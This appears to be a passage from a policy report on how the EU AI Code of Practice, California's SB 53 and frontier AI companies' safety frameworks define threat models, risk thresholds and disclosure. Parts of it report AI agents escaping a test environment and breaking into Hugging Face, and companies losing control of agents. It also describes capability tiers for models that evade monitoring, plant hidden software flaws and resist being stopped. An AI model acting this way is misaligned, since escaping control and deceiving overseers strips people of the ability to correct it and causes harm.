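Signatories have to disclose much less to the public. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish summaries of their framework and model reports only if and insofar as "necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results. Signatories don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

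The AI Office keeps most of what it receives confidential. The drafters cite Article 78 of the Act, which requires officials to respect trade secrets and other confidential business information. A company can therefore file detailed scenarios with the Office, publish none of them and still comply fully with the Code. California's SB 53, by contrast, makes publishing the framework a legal duty.

Publishing the steps of a biological attack could help an attacker, so a public document might leave them out. A confidential filing can include them, which lets a regulator ask why the developer tested one step and not another, and compare the scenario with the exam questions the developer used. Companies may also be more willing to describe a frightening scenario if journalists and competitors will not see it.

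Because the scenarios are secret, the public can't tell a careful one from an empty one. SaferAI can't distinguish a company that files excellent scenarios but publishes vague thresholds from one that files nothing of value. Secrecy also weakens the link between "appropriate" and the state of the art, because a developer can't match the best scenarios without some idea of what they contain. The recital on cooperation encourages companies to share testing methods, but nothing obliges them to share scenarios.

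If signatories do only what the chapter requires, their published frameworks should cover more dangers and add measurable tiers, but still give little detail about the actor or the steps leading to harm. Google had signed the Code by the time Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025. The revision kept the company's scenarios private, which fits the expected lack of detail. But it also removed numbers from the thresholds, whereas the Code would lead one to expect more of them.

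The Code's list of specified risks can have a wider effect than its rule on scenarios, as the case of harmful manipulation shows. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and signed the Code that summer. As a signatory, it must develop scenarios and tiers for manipulation, either by restoring the risk to its main framework or by covering it in a separate document for the regulator.

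### Changelogs and yearly reviews

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to keep a changelog "describing how and why" they updated a framework, with a version number and a date. xAI's unexplained revision of August 2025 and OpenAI's incomplete list of changes from April 2025 would not meet this standard.

Signatories must also review the framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. A serious incident can be such a reason, even if it involved a similar model from another company. The review covers whether the framework suits the models the company expects to have over the next year and whether the company has kept to it, including any breaches and the reasons for them.

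Complete changelogs with honest reasons would make it much easier to tell why a threat model changed. The AI Office will receive every update unredacted, but outsiders may not see the full changelogs, since Measure 10.2 requires only a summary of the updates. Even a full changelog would need careful reading, because a company writing to its regulator has a motive to present each change as an improvement.

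### Three drafts and a late final text

The experts published their first draft in November 2024 and the second on 19 December. The European Commission described the third draft, published in March 2025, as more streamlined than the first two, with 16 commitments on safety and security. The final text has ten. The lower count doesn't prove that the duties became lighter, since drafters can merge commitments without dropping any.

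The drafters collected comments on each version. The opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives 30 March as the deadline for written feedback, and the drafters also held workshops with the companies that would have to comply. The final version was due in May and came out in July. In the meantime, according to the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, companies were complaining that the EU's digital rules as a whole were too burdensome. The chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but did not say what they had given up or for whom.

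Industry pressure would explain why the scenario rule leaves so much to the developer, but so would the state of the science, since the chairs could hardly have prescribed an untried format for manipulation scenarios. The exact description of who might steal model weights suggests that the science mattered, because security experts had agreed on how to classify attackers but biosecurity experts had not agreed on how to classify novices. Industry pressure may have mattered too.

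### Who signed

On 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, the Commission announced that 26 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft (Kroet, 2025). Meta had already said it would not sign. The Commission listed 28 full signatories by April 2026 and 21 in September. Eight companies, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. None of the eight develops frontier models.

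Six of the twelve companies that METR counts as having published a safety framework signed the full Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA are not on the list of signatories. Mistral signed the full Code, although METR lists it among the companies that promised a framework in Seoul and did not publish one. If Mistral sells a model with systemic risk, it must now give the AI Office a framework, which the public might see only in summary.

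Meta published eight risk scenarios five months before the final Code, which requires them, and then refused to sign it. This counts against any claim that the Code taught developers to write scenarios. Meta is also a weaker comparison case than it looks. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs, and the Commission will use the Code as a guide when it judges companies that comply in their own way. The Act applies to G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA only if they put a model the Act covers on the EU market.

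### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission had no power to enforce these duties during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, so the chapter's wording is the standard officials will check first for those developers.

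The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the chairs had urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 and complained that nobody in the office was responsible for following developments at the frontier. A small team can read a dozen model reports closely, but it would struggle to rerun many of the tests behind them.

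The AI Office's powers took effect days after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and the office soon used them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions under Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, recalls that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

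On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for the developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

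Officials asked these questions in private, so any improvement in the answers may never appear in a published framework. A company might also publish less to avoid a dispute. Enforcement could have caused only changes that developers made after August 2026, but the prospect of it may have influenced earlier ones.

### The signatory taskforce

The signatories meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, and two of its 2026 meetings dealt with questions the chapter leaves open. At the taskforce's third meeting, in March, they discussed how to forecast when models will reach higher capability levels and how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a summary from a civil society project, reports one proposal to combine the companies' forecasts into an industry-wide view.

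Signatories to the Code must put timeline estimates in their frameworks and may draw on forecasts they produce together. A combined forecast would let companies keep their own plans private, but it would also hide the fact that one company expects dangerous capabilities much sooner than the rest. Developers had published less about manipulation than about any other risk the Code specifies. Appendix 1.4 mentions large populations and "high-stakes decision-makers" as targets, which is slightly more definite than Google DeepMind's undefined "high stakes contexts". Signatories were still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios eight months after the Code was finalized, which suggests that the Code required this work before there was a method for doing it.

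In July the taskforce discussed clauses that let a developer go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had such provisions in their 2025 frameworks. The Code's rule on going ahead with a model makes no exception for competitors' actions, though it exempts companies from the security duties for models weaker than one that anybody can download. The office's advice is more permissive than a strict reading of the rule, but stricter than Google DeepMind's wording, which did not limit the clause to exceptional cases.

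The AI Office is also paying for evaluations of biological threats. SecureBio (2026) announced in February 2026 that it would develop them as part of a group, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that will monitor how AI expands access to CBRN weapons. SaferAI and GovAI are also members. If the office gets its own biological tests, it will have a fixed standard for judging developers' scenarios.

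For now it has little to compare them with. GovAI concluded in October 2026 that the rules leave developers so much discretion that their biological evaluations use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes them hard to compare. Its report recommends that developers report the uplift from their models in a standard format and link each capability threshold to a named response. GovAI has an interest in more work of this kind because it belongs to the group advising the office, but the problem it describes follows directly from the chapter, which prescribes neither a baseline nor a format. Some of its recommendations would need new guidance or a revised Code. The chairs suggested a review every two years, which would put the first in July 2027.

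## California's SB 53 and later American rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks on their websites and follow them, whereas the EU Code lets signatories keep most of what they write private. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's overview, *California's SB 53*, describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI.

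### Whom the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Only "large frontier developers" must publish a framework. These are companies that have trained or begun to train such a model and whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models need only provide a short report with each new model, on matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

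Neither test measures how dangerous a model is, so a model as capable as those the law covers would fall outside it if trained with few enough operations. The legislature expected its definitions to become outdated, and from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether and how to update them.

### Three pathways to catastrophe

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three ways a model could do this, each of which is a threat model in outline. The table shows how they score on the six elements.

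| Element | Weapons | Unsupervised cyberattack or crime | Evading control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone | The model itself | The model itself |
| Help from the model | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Does the work with no meaningful human oversight | Escapes the control of its developer or user |
| Steps | None | None | None |
| Size of harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | The same | The same |
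| Baseline | Public information from sources other than AI models of this kind | None | None |
| Test result | None | None | None |

The most precise part of the law is its harm threshold, which the legislature set far below those some developers use. The law's dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the one in OpenAI's 2025 framework.

SB 53 also sets a strict baseline. It excludes risks from information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the only other source is a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk because a rival's model provides similar information, as under Anthropic's 2023 baseline.

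The cyber pathway covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. If the criminals in the invented hospital attack directed the model throughout, their attack would probably fall outside California's definition no matter how many patients died. Most published cyber thresholds concern this kind of help to human attackers. The pathways also omit harmful manipulation, which is one of the EU's four specified risks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

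### Thresholds without a standard

Under SB 53, a framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, incident response, and the risks of using a model inside the company. For thresholds, it must describe the approach to "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds may have several tiers.

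That clause lets developers keep the thresholds they already use and requires them only to describe how they approach those thresholds. Unlike the EU Code, it does not require thresholds to be measurable, and developers do not have to explain why they chose one level over another. A company could write that it considers a model dangerous when experts judge that it gives novices meaningful uplift, and a regulator would struggle to show that the company had broken the clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

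The legislature's findings in SB 53 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the operative text standardises only the list of subjects and lets each developer decide what to write under each one. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing it (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), still counted how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California had to make.

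Two other duties partly make up for this. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, so readers can compare the results with the thresholds. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

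### Changes, redactions and fines

SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, to publish the new version with a justification. xAI's unexplained revision of August 2025 would have broken this rule. OpenAI's incomplete list of changes might have passed, since the law requires a justification for the modification, not a full list of edits. The law also leaves "material" undefined, so a company could treat removing a number from a threshold as a wording change. The EU Code requires a fuller changelog, but California's justification is public.

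Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. These descriptions could let readers distinguish a biological threat model whose steps the developer withheld from one that never included any. However, the rule covers only material cut from the document, so it does not require a company to describe scenarios that it keeps in a separate internal file.

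The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a compliant document, making a materially false or misleading statement about its risks, failing to report a serious incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while the EU can fine the same company up to €15 million.

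The law does not punish a false statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. It makes no such exception when a developer violates its own framework, which matters to developers deciding how precisely to define a threshold.

### How the audits disappeared

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. According to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database, it would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and to show the Attorney General the unredacted report on request. It would also have required them to remain able to shut a model down promptly. Both chambers passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for technology companies, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was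 too broad and not properly based on risk (*An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI*, 2025).

To certify that a company followed its safety protocol, an auditor has to decide what counts as following it, which is hard when a threshold is as vague as "meaningful uplift". Yearly audits would probably have pushed companies towards more exact thresholds, even though the bill did not require such precision.

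After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Its guiding idea was "trust but verify". As Singer and colleagues explain it, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they hold most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it so that public bodies can check their claims. In July, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the report, and his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the amendments as building on that approach.

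Much of the verification then dropped out. The committee's analysis lists what the authors gave up to meet opponents' concerns:

- independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- a maximum fine of $10 million, cut to $1 million;
- coverage of developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million;
- public disclosure of risk assessments for models that companies use internally;
- a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities", which the authors folded into the definition of catastrophic risk.

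Winshell (2025), in the San Francisco Public Press report *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The enacted law still protects employees from retaliation when they report dangers to the Attorney General, and it requires developers to report certain incidents. But nobody has the job of judging whether a threshold is adequate.

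### Detail, vagueness and the cost of a promise

One argument that SB 53 encourages detailed frameworks is that it requires every large developer to publish one. Outsiders can then compare the documents, and a company with a thin one looks careless. The legislature found that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". The law may also help companies that want to be exact. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* observes that much of it codifies what major companies already claim to do, which levels the playing field, so a careful developer loses less by committing itself. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that all three leading developers had walked back or worked around their commitments and that "no external standard stood in the way". SB 53's 30-day rule makes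 this harder because a company that walks back a commitment has to give a reason in public.

Scrutiny alone had little effect before SB 53, as the 2025 revisions by OpenAI and Google DeepMind showed. A law that mostly requires what companies already do gives them little reason to do more.

The penalty clause could have the opposite effect and encourage vague thresholds. Suppose that one developer sets its biological threshold at a 20 percent success rate in a trial with undergraduates, and another sets it at "meaningful uplift". Each tests a model, finds a rate of 25 percent and releases the model without further safeguards. The first has broken its framework, and because the clause has no good-faith exception, it cannot defend itself by saying it honestly believed the trial was unrepresentative. The second can argue that 25 percent was not meaningful. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting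 New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists failure to publish or update a framework among the possible violations, but a developer can avoid that violation with a vague framework as well as with an exact one.

A $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, but other plaintiffs can also use the company's public statements against it. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, which long predates SB 53. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by quoting the defendants' own statements, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Most of these statements come from interviews, essays and a stock-market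 filing, not from frameworks. Still, a company lawyer who reads the complaint is unlikely to recommend publishing a more vivid account of how a model could kill people.

The two incentives probably act on different parts of a framework. A developer risks little by promising that a committee will review every release, because it can be nearly certain of keeping that promise, or by copying the law's figures for deaths and damage. But it can't know in advance what a hard test will show, so exact wording about test results is the most dangerous for the company, as well as the most useful to everyone else. If so, SB 53 should produce precise procedures and definitions of harm but loose thresholds. Developers would be unlikely to admit to loosening a threshold for legal reasons, so the evidence has to come from the frameworks published under the law.

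### Enforcement in 2026

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found the attack below the law's threshold for reporting. This is because the law counts theft of model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents only if someone is killed or injured, and harm from a catastrophic risk only if such a risk has materialised. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An earlier draft was broader, but the final version limits some categories to incidents that cause harm. According to Pho, Wiener now thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047.

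Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued on 16 November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, describes claims under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and mentions none under SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company flouted its own policies.

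Bonta sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, even though SB 53 specifically punishes companies for breaking their own safety policies. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation, compared with a maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53. But Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, as Boone (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. SB 53 gives the Attorney General only fines for a broken framework. Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. If a court agrees, publishing a safety statement will carry a legal risk well beyond SB 53's penalties. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

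In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) gives 16 November as the deadline for these recommendations. California has also passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. The proposals would add checks on what companies do, but would not specify what a threat model should contain.

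### Other states and the federal government

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. That version would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York later enacted the law, and Illinois followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) described the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It judged mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* adds that California and New York both require transparency reports with risk assessments. None of these descriptions mentions a duty to specify who would cause a harm or by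 what steps.

The federal government has mostly tried to stop states from regulating AI. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general, including Bonta, wrote to Congress opposing a provision in the annual defence bill that would have overridden state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Moses writes that a litigation task force at the Department of Justice now targets California's laws. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law that preempts it.

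A federal rule could also preserve the state laws in substance. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a frontier developer's June 2026 plan to write SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law into federal law and then bar the states from adding to them. If Congress copied the threshold clause, developers nationwide would have to describe their thresholds, but no state could require those thresholds to be measurable. According to Lawfare, an executive order that month instead called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Officials could then run their own tests regardless of how a framework is worded, but the order does not ask companies to publish anything more precise.

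On 29 September 2026, a year after Newsom signed SB 53, leading companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. None of these steps requires publishing a threat model. The auditors may still ask for one privately, since it is hard to judge whether a control is adequate without knowing what attack or failure it is meant to prevent.

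## Documents written to comply with the new rules

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to the EU Code and SB 53 by writing a second document in addition to its main framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. xAI has only one framework and rewrote it twice, for California in December 2025 and for the EU in June 2026. These texts are the most direct evidence of how the two laws affected published threat models, because the companies wrote them for regulators and mostly name the law they are responding to.

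### Why two companies keep two documents

Anthropic announced that the new document would address SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI (2026) likewise calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says its new document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements.

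The split has a practical reason. OpenAI's compliance document covers only the models that fall under the two laws, which define them by the computing power used in training. The Preparedness Framework has no such limit, so a dangerous model trained with too little computing power to fall under either law would still have to pass OpenAI's own tests.

The split also affects which promises can lead to a fine. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a company that designates a separate document as that framework leaves its voluntary policy less exposed to the penalty. Anthropic wrote in December that the law ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", which is true of the compliance document. But when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, SB 53's duty to justify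 changes did not clearly apply. Anthropic published a long explanation anyway. Voluntary policies can still carry legal risk, since California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on a consumer law that covers any misleading public promise.

Having two documents also makes it harder to follow a commitment over time. Zhu traced Anthropic's plans for security audits. The older policy expected independent validation of the company's threat modelling, audits of a sample of its controls, and periodic attacks by renowned outside experts. After the February rewrite, the nearest counterpart was a sentence in the compliance document saying that Anthropic's controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic's explanation of the rewrite does not connect the two, so someone who read only the main policy would conclude that the commitment had been dropped.

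### Anthropic's thresholds follow its voluntary policy

Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation, and sorts a model's abilities into tiers for each. Its changelog, which Zhu reproduces, records three revisions in seven months. Each came within about two weeks of a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Compliance framework | Changes to the risk tiers | Preceding version of the main policy |
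|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 19 December 2025 | First version | 2.2, May 2025 |
| Version 1.1, 2 March 2026 | Tiers revised in all four categories; first tiers for harmful manipulation | 3.0, 24 February |
| Version 1.2, 8 June 2026 | Automated AI research; novel chemical and biological weapons | 3.3, 26 May |
| Version 2, 24 July 2026 | Automated AI research | 3.4, 8 July |

In the March entry, Anthropic attributes the new tiers to its "evolving threat models and capability assessments", and no entry cites a regulator. The wording supports Anthropic's account. On 26 May, Anthropic wrote in the version history of its main policy that it had revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and it used the same phrase in the compliance changelog 13 days later. In the July entry, Anthropic states that the change brings the tier into line with its *Responsible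 Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic therefore changed these thresholds in the voluntary policy first and then in the legal document.

Only the manipulation tiers have no counterpart in the version history of the main policy, and Anthropic calls them "nascent". Its December announcement listed only the other three categories, while a later page on its voluntary commitments lists all four.

The June entry says that Anthropic revised the tier for automated AI research partly to "clarify how the threshold is operationalized", which would improve the last of the six elements, a result that a test could show. The main policy gives a better idea of what had been unclear. Its threshold referred to AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate at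 which AI capabilities improve. The two can differ, because researchers who are twice as productive may still have to wait for the same computers. The clarified version has a quantity and a dated baseline, so an outsider could at least argue about whether the pace had doubled.

None of the changelog entries mentions an attacker, a step towards an attack or the size of a harm. They also leave out the old and new wording of the thresholds, and Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the document. A reader can learn why Anthropic changed a tier, but can't check whether it became stricter, looser or clearer. This makes the document with legal force harder to audit than Anthropic's voluntary policy, for which it publishes marked-up copies of most revisions.

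### OpenAI's old thresholds and a new definition of harm

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a different legal status in California and the EU. Under California's SB 53 it is the framework itself, which the Attorney General can hold the company to, while under the EU Code it is only the public summary of a fuller framework. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks, and combines other duties in the same way. It records changes and their justifications in a changelog within 30 days, as California requires, and reviews the framework at least every 12 months, which satisfies both jurisdictions.

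Most of the thresholds come from the 2025 Preparedness Framework. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 is the old High threshold and Tier 3 is the old Critical one. For cyber offence, Tier 2 repeats the old High wording and adds an actor, small organisations that could not otherwise expand their operations.

The definition of harm did change. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new document includes any risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident, which is close to the definition in California's SB 53. But SB 53 also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI's definition doesn't mention. A chemical attack that badly injured 60 people and killed none would meet the law's casualty threshold but not OpenAI's. Because OpenAI says its definition "includes"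 these risks, the company could still count such an attack, but the definition doesn't require it to.

OpenAI sharply lowered its harm figures but barely changed its capability thresholds. This may not matter much for biological weapons, since a novice who can make a known pathogen could kill 50 people or 5,000. It does matter in cybersecurity. If a gang used a model's advice to do $2 billion of damage to several companies, that would meet OpenAI's definition of a systemic risk. Yet the model could remain in Tier 1 as long as it helped with known methods and did not automate the attack, since the examples for that tier include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations".

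The new Tier 1 restores part of the scale that OpenAI removed in 2025 when it deleted its Low and Medium levels, but its boundary with Tier 2 is unclear. For weapons, a Tier 1 model gives step-by-step guidance "with specific parameters" and addresses common failures unprompted, while a Tier 2 model gives advice that resembles an expert's and makes successful troubleshooting possible. Two testers who watched the same model help a student rescue a failed experiment could easily disagree about its tier.

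The Code requires tiers to be measurable. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" and writes that its weapons tiers quantify a model's abilities, but neither table contains a score, a success rate or a number of participants. OpenAI explains that its first round of tests has performance levels, fixed in advance, that indicate when a model may have reached a new tier, but it does not publish them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) had already found no clear mapping from the earlier thresholds to particular tests. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, this document does not tie particular safeguards to particular tiers. OpenAI may have supplied all of these details to the AI Office in the fuller version.

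Loss of control gained the most detail. In 2025 OpenAI listed self-copying models as a research topic without thresholds. It now has three tiers for a model that escapes human direction. At Tier 2, a model does the work of an expert on long tasks and reliably evades several kinds of monitoring. For example, it can insert hidden flaws in software "that survive expert review". A tester could measure this by having the model plant flaws, having professionals look for them, and counting the ones they miss. At Tier 3, the model can also acquire resources while people try to stop it. OpenAI still doesn't explain how such a model would go on to kill anyone, and it calls all these tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

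OpenAI's definition of loss of control also includes language from California law about conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. None of the tiers covers such conduct, so readers cannot tell how OpenAI tests whether a model might extort money, or at what point the result would matter.

OpenAI removed harmful manipulation from its main framework in April 2025 but covers it again in its compliance document. It names election interference and influence operations as examples, but it sets no tiers for manipulation and estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three categories. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release deals with manipulation better than testing before release. This argument has some merit, because the damage from an influence campaign depends on how many accounts it uses and whom it reaches, which laboratory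 tests don't measure. But monitoring can only find a campaign that has already begun, and the Code calls for capability tiers for manipulation as well as for the other specified risks.

### xAI's two rewrites

xAI's August 2025 framework was called a Risk Management Framework. xAI (2025) renamed it a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December, close to the term in SB 53, and wrote that it complies with the law. The other changes were slight. Where xAI had written in August of "significant risks", it now wrote of significant risks "including catastrophic risks", and it quoted California's definition in full in a footnote. The law's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries took the place of xAI's own figure of 100 deaths. Zhu counted only nine material changes.

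xAI kept the parts of its threat model that made it useful to outsiders. It still listed the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which its filters block help, and still set numerical limits on answering restricted questions and on lying in the MASK benchmark. It also planned to add limits on other benchmarks.

Six months later, in the version that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) no longer named any benchmark or gave any limit. It wrote instead that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk, "incorporating a margin of security", to decide whether that risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The sentence follows the Code's Measure 4.1 almost word for word, with "margin of security" in place of "safety margin". But Measure 4.1 instructs companies to set criteria and a margin, and xAI repeated the instruction without publishing the criteria.

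Much of xAI's June document follows the Code. Its list of information to gather, which runs from web searches and literature reviews to "lay interviews" and research on vulnerable groups, follows the Code's own list of suggestions, as does its list of possible tests. Human uplift studies are among the tests that xAI's evaluations "may include", so the company has not promised to run one.

Other sentences in xAI's document match OpenAI's, which was published 33 days earlier. Two consecutive sentences on how to weigh remaining risk are identical in both, and several more differ only in the company's name or in how they end. Identical sentences that do not come from the Code are hard to explain unless one company copied the other or both used the same adviser. Shared headings would be weaker evidence, because the Code supplies them and METR had already arranged its example framework around the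 same four risks and a set of tiers. In one of the matching sentences, xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's document sets out its tiers on the pages after that sentence, but xAI's contains none. xAI's document also omits the example OpenAI uses to explain its safety margin, which is that OpenAI has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

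The table compares what the two companies published about biological and chemical weapons.

| Element | OpenAI, May 2026 (Tier 2) | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Bad actor", no skill level | "Malicious actor", no skill level |
| Help from the model | Like direct contact with an expert | Detailed information or substantial help with listed steps | Speeding progress through unlisted steps |
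| Steps | None | Five | Mentioned, none listed |
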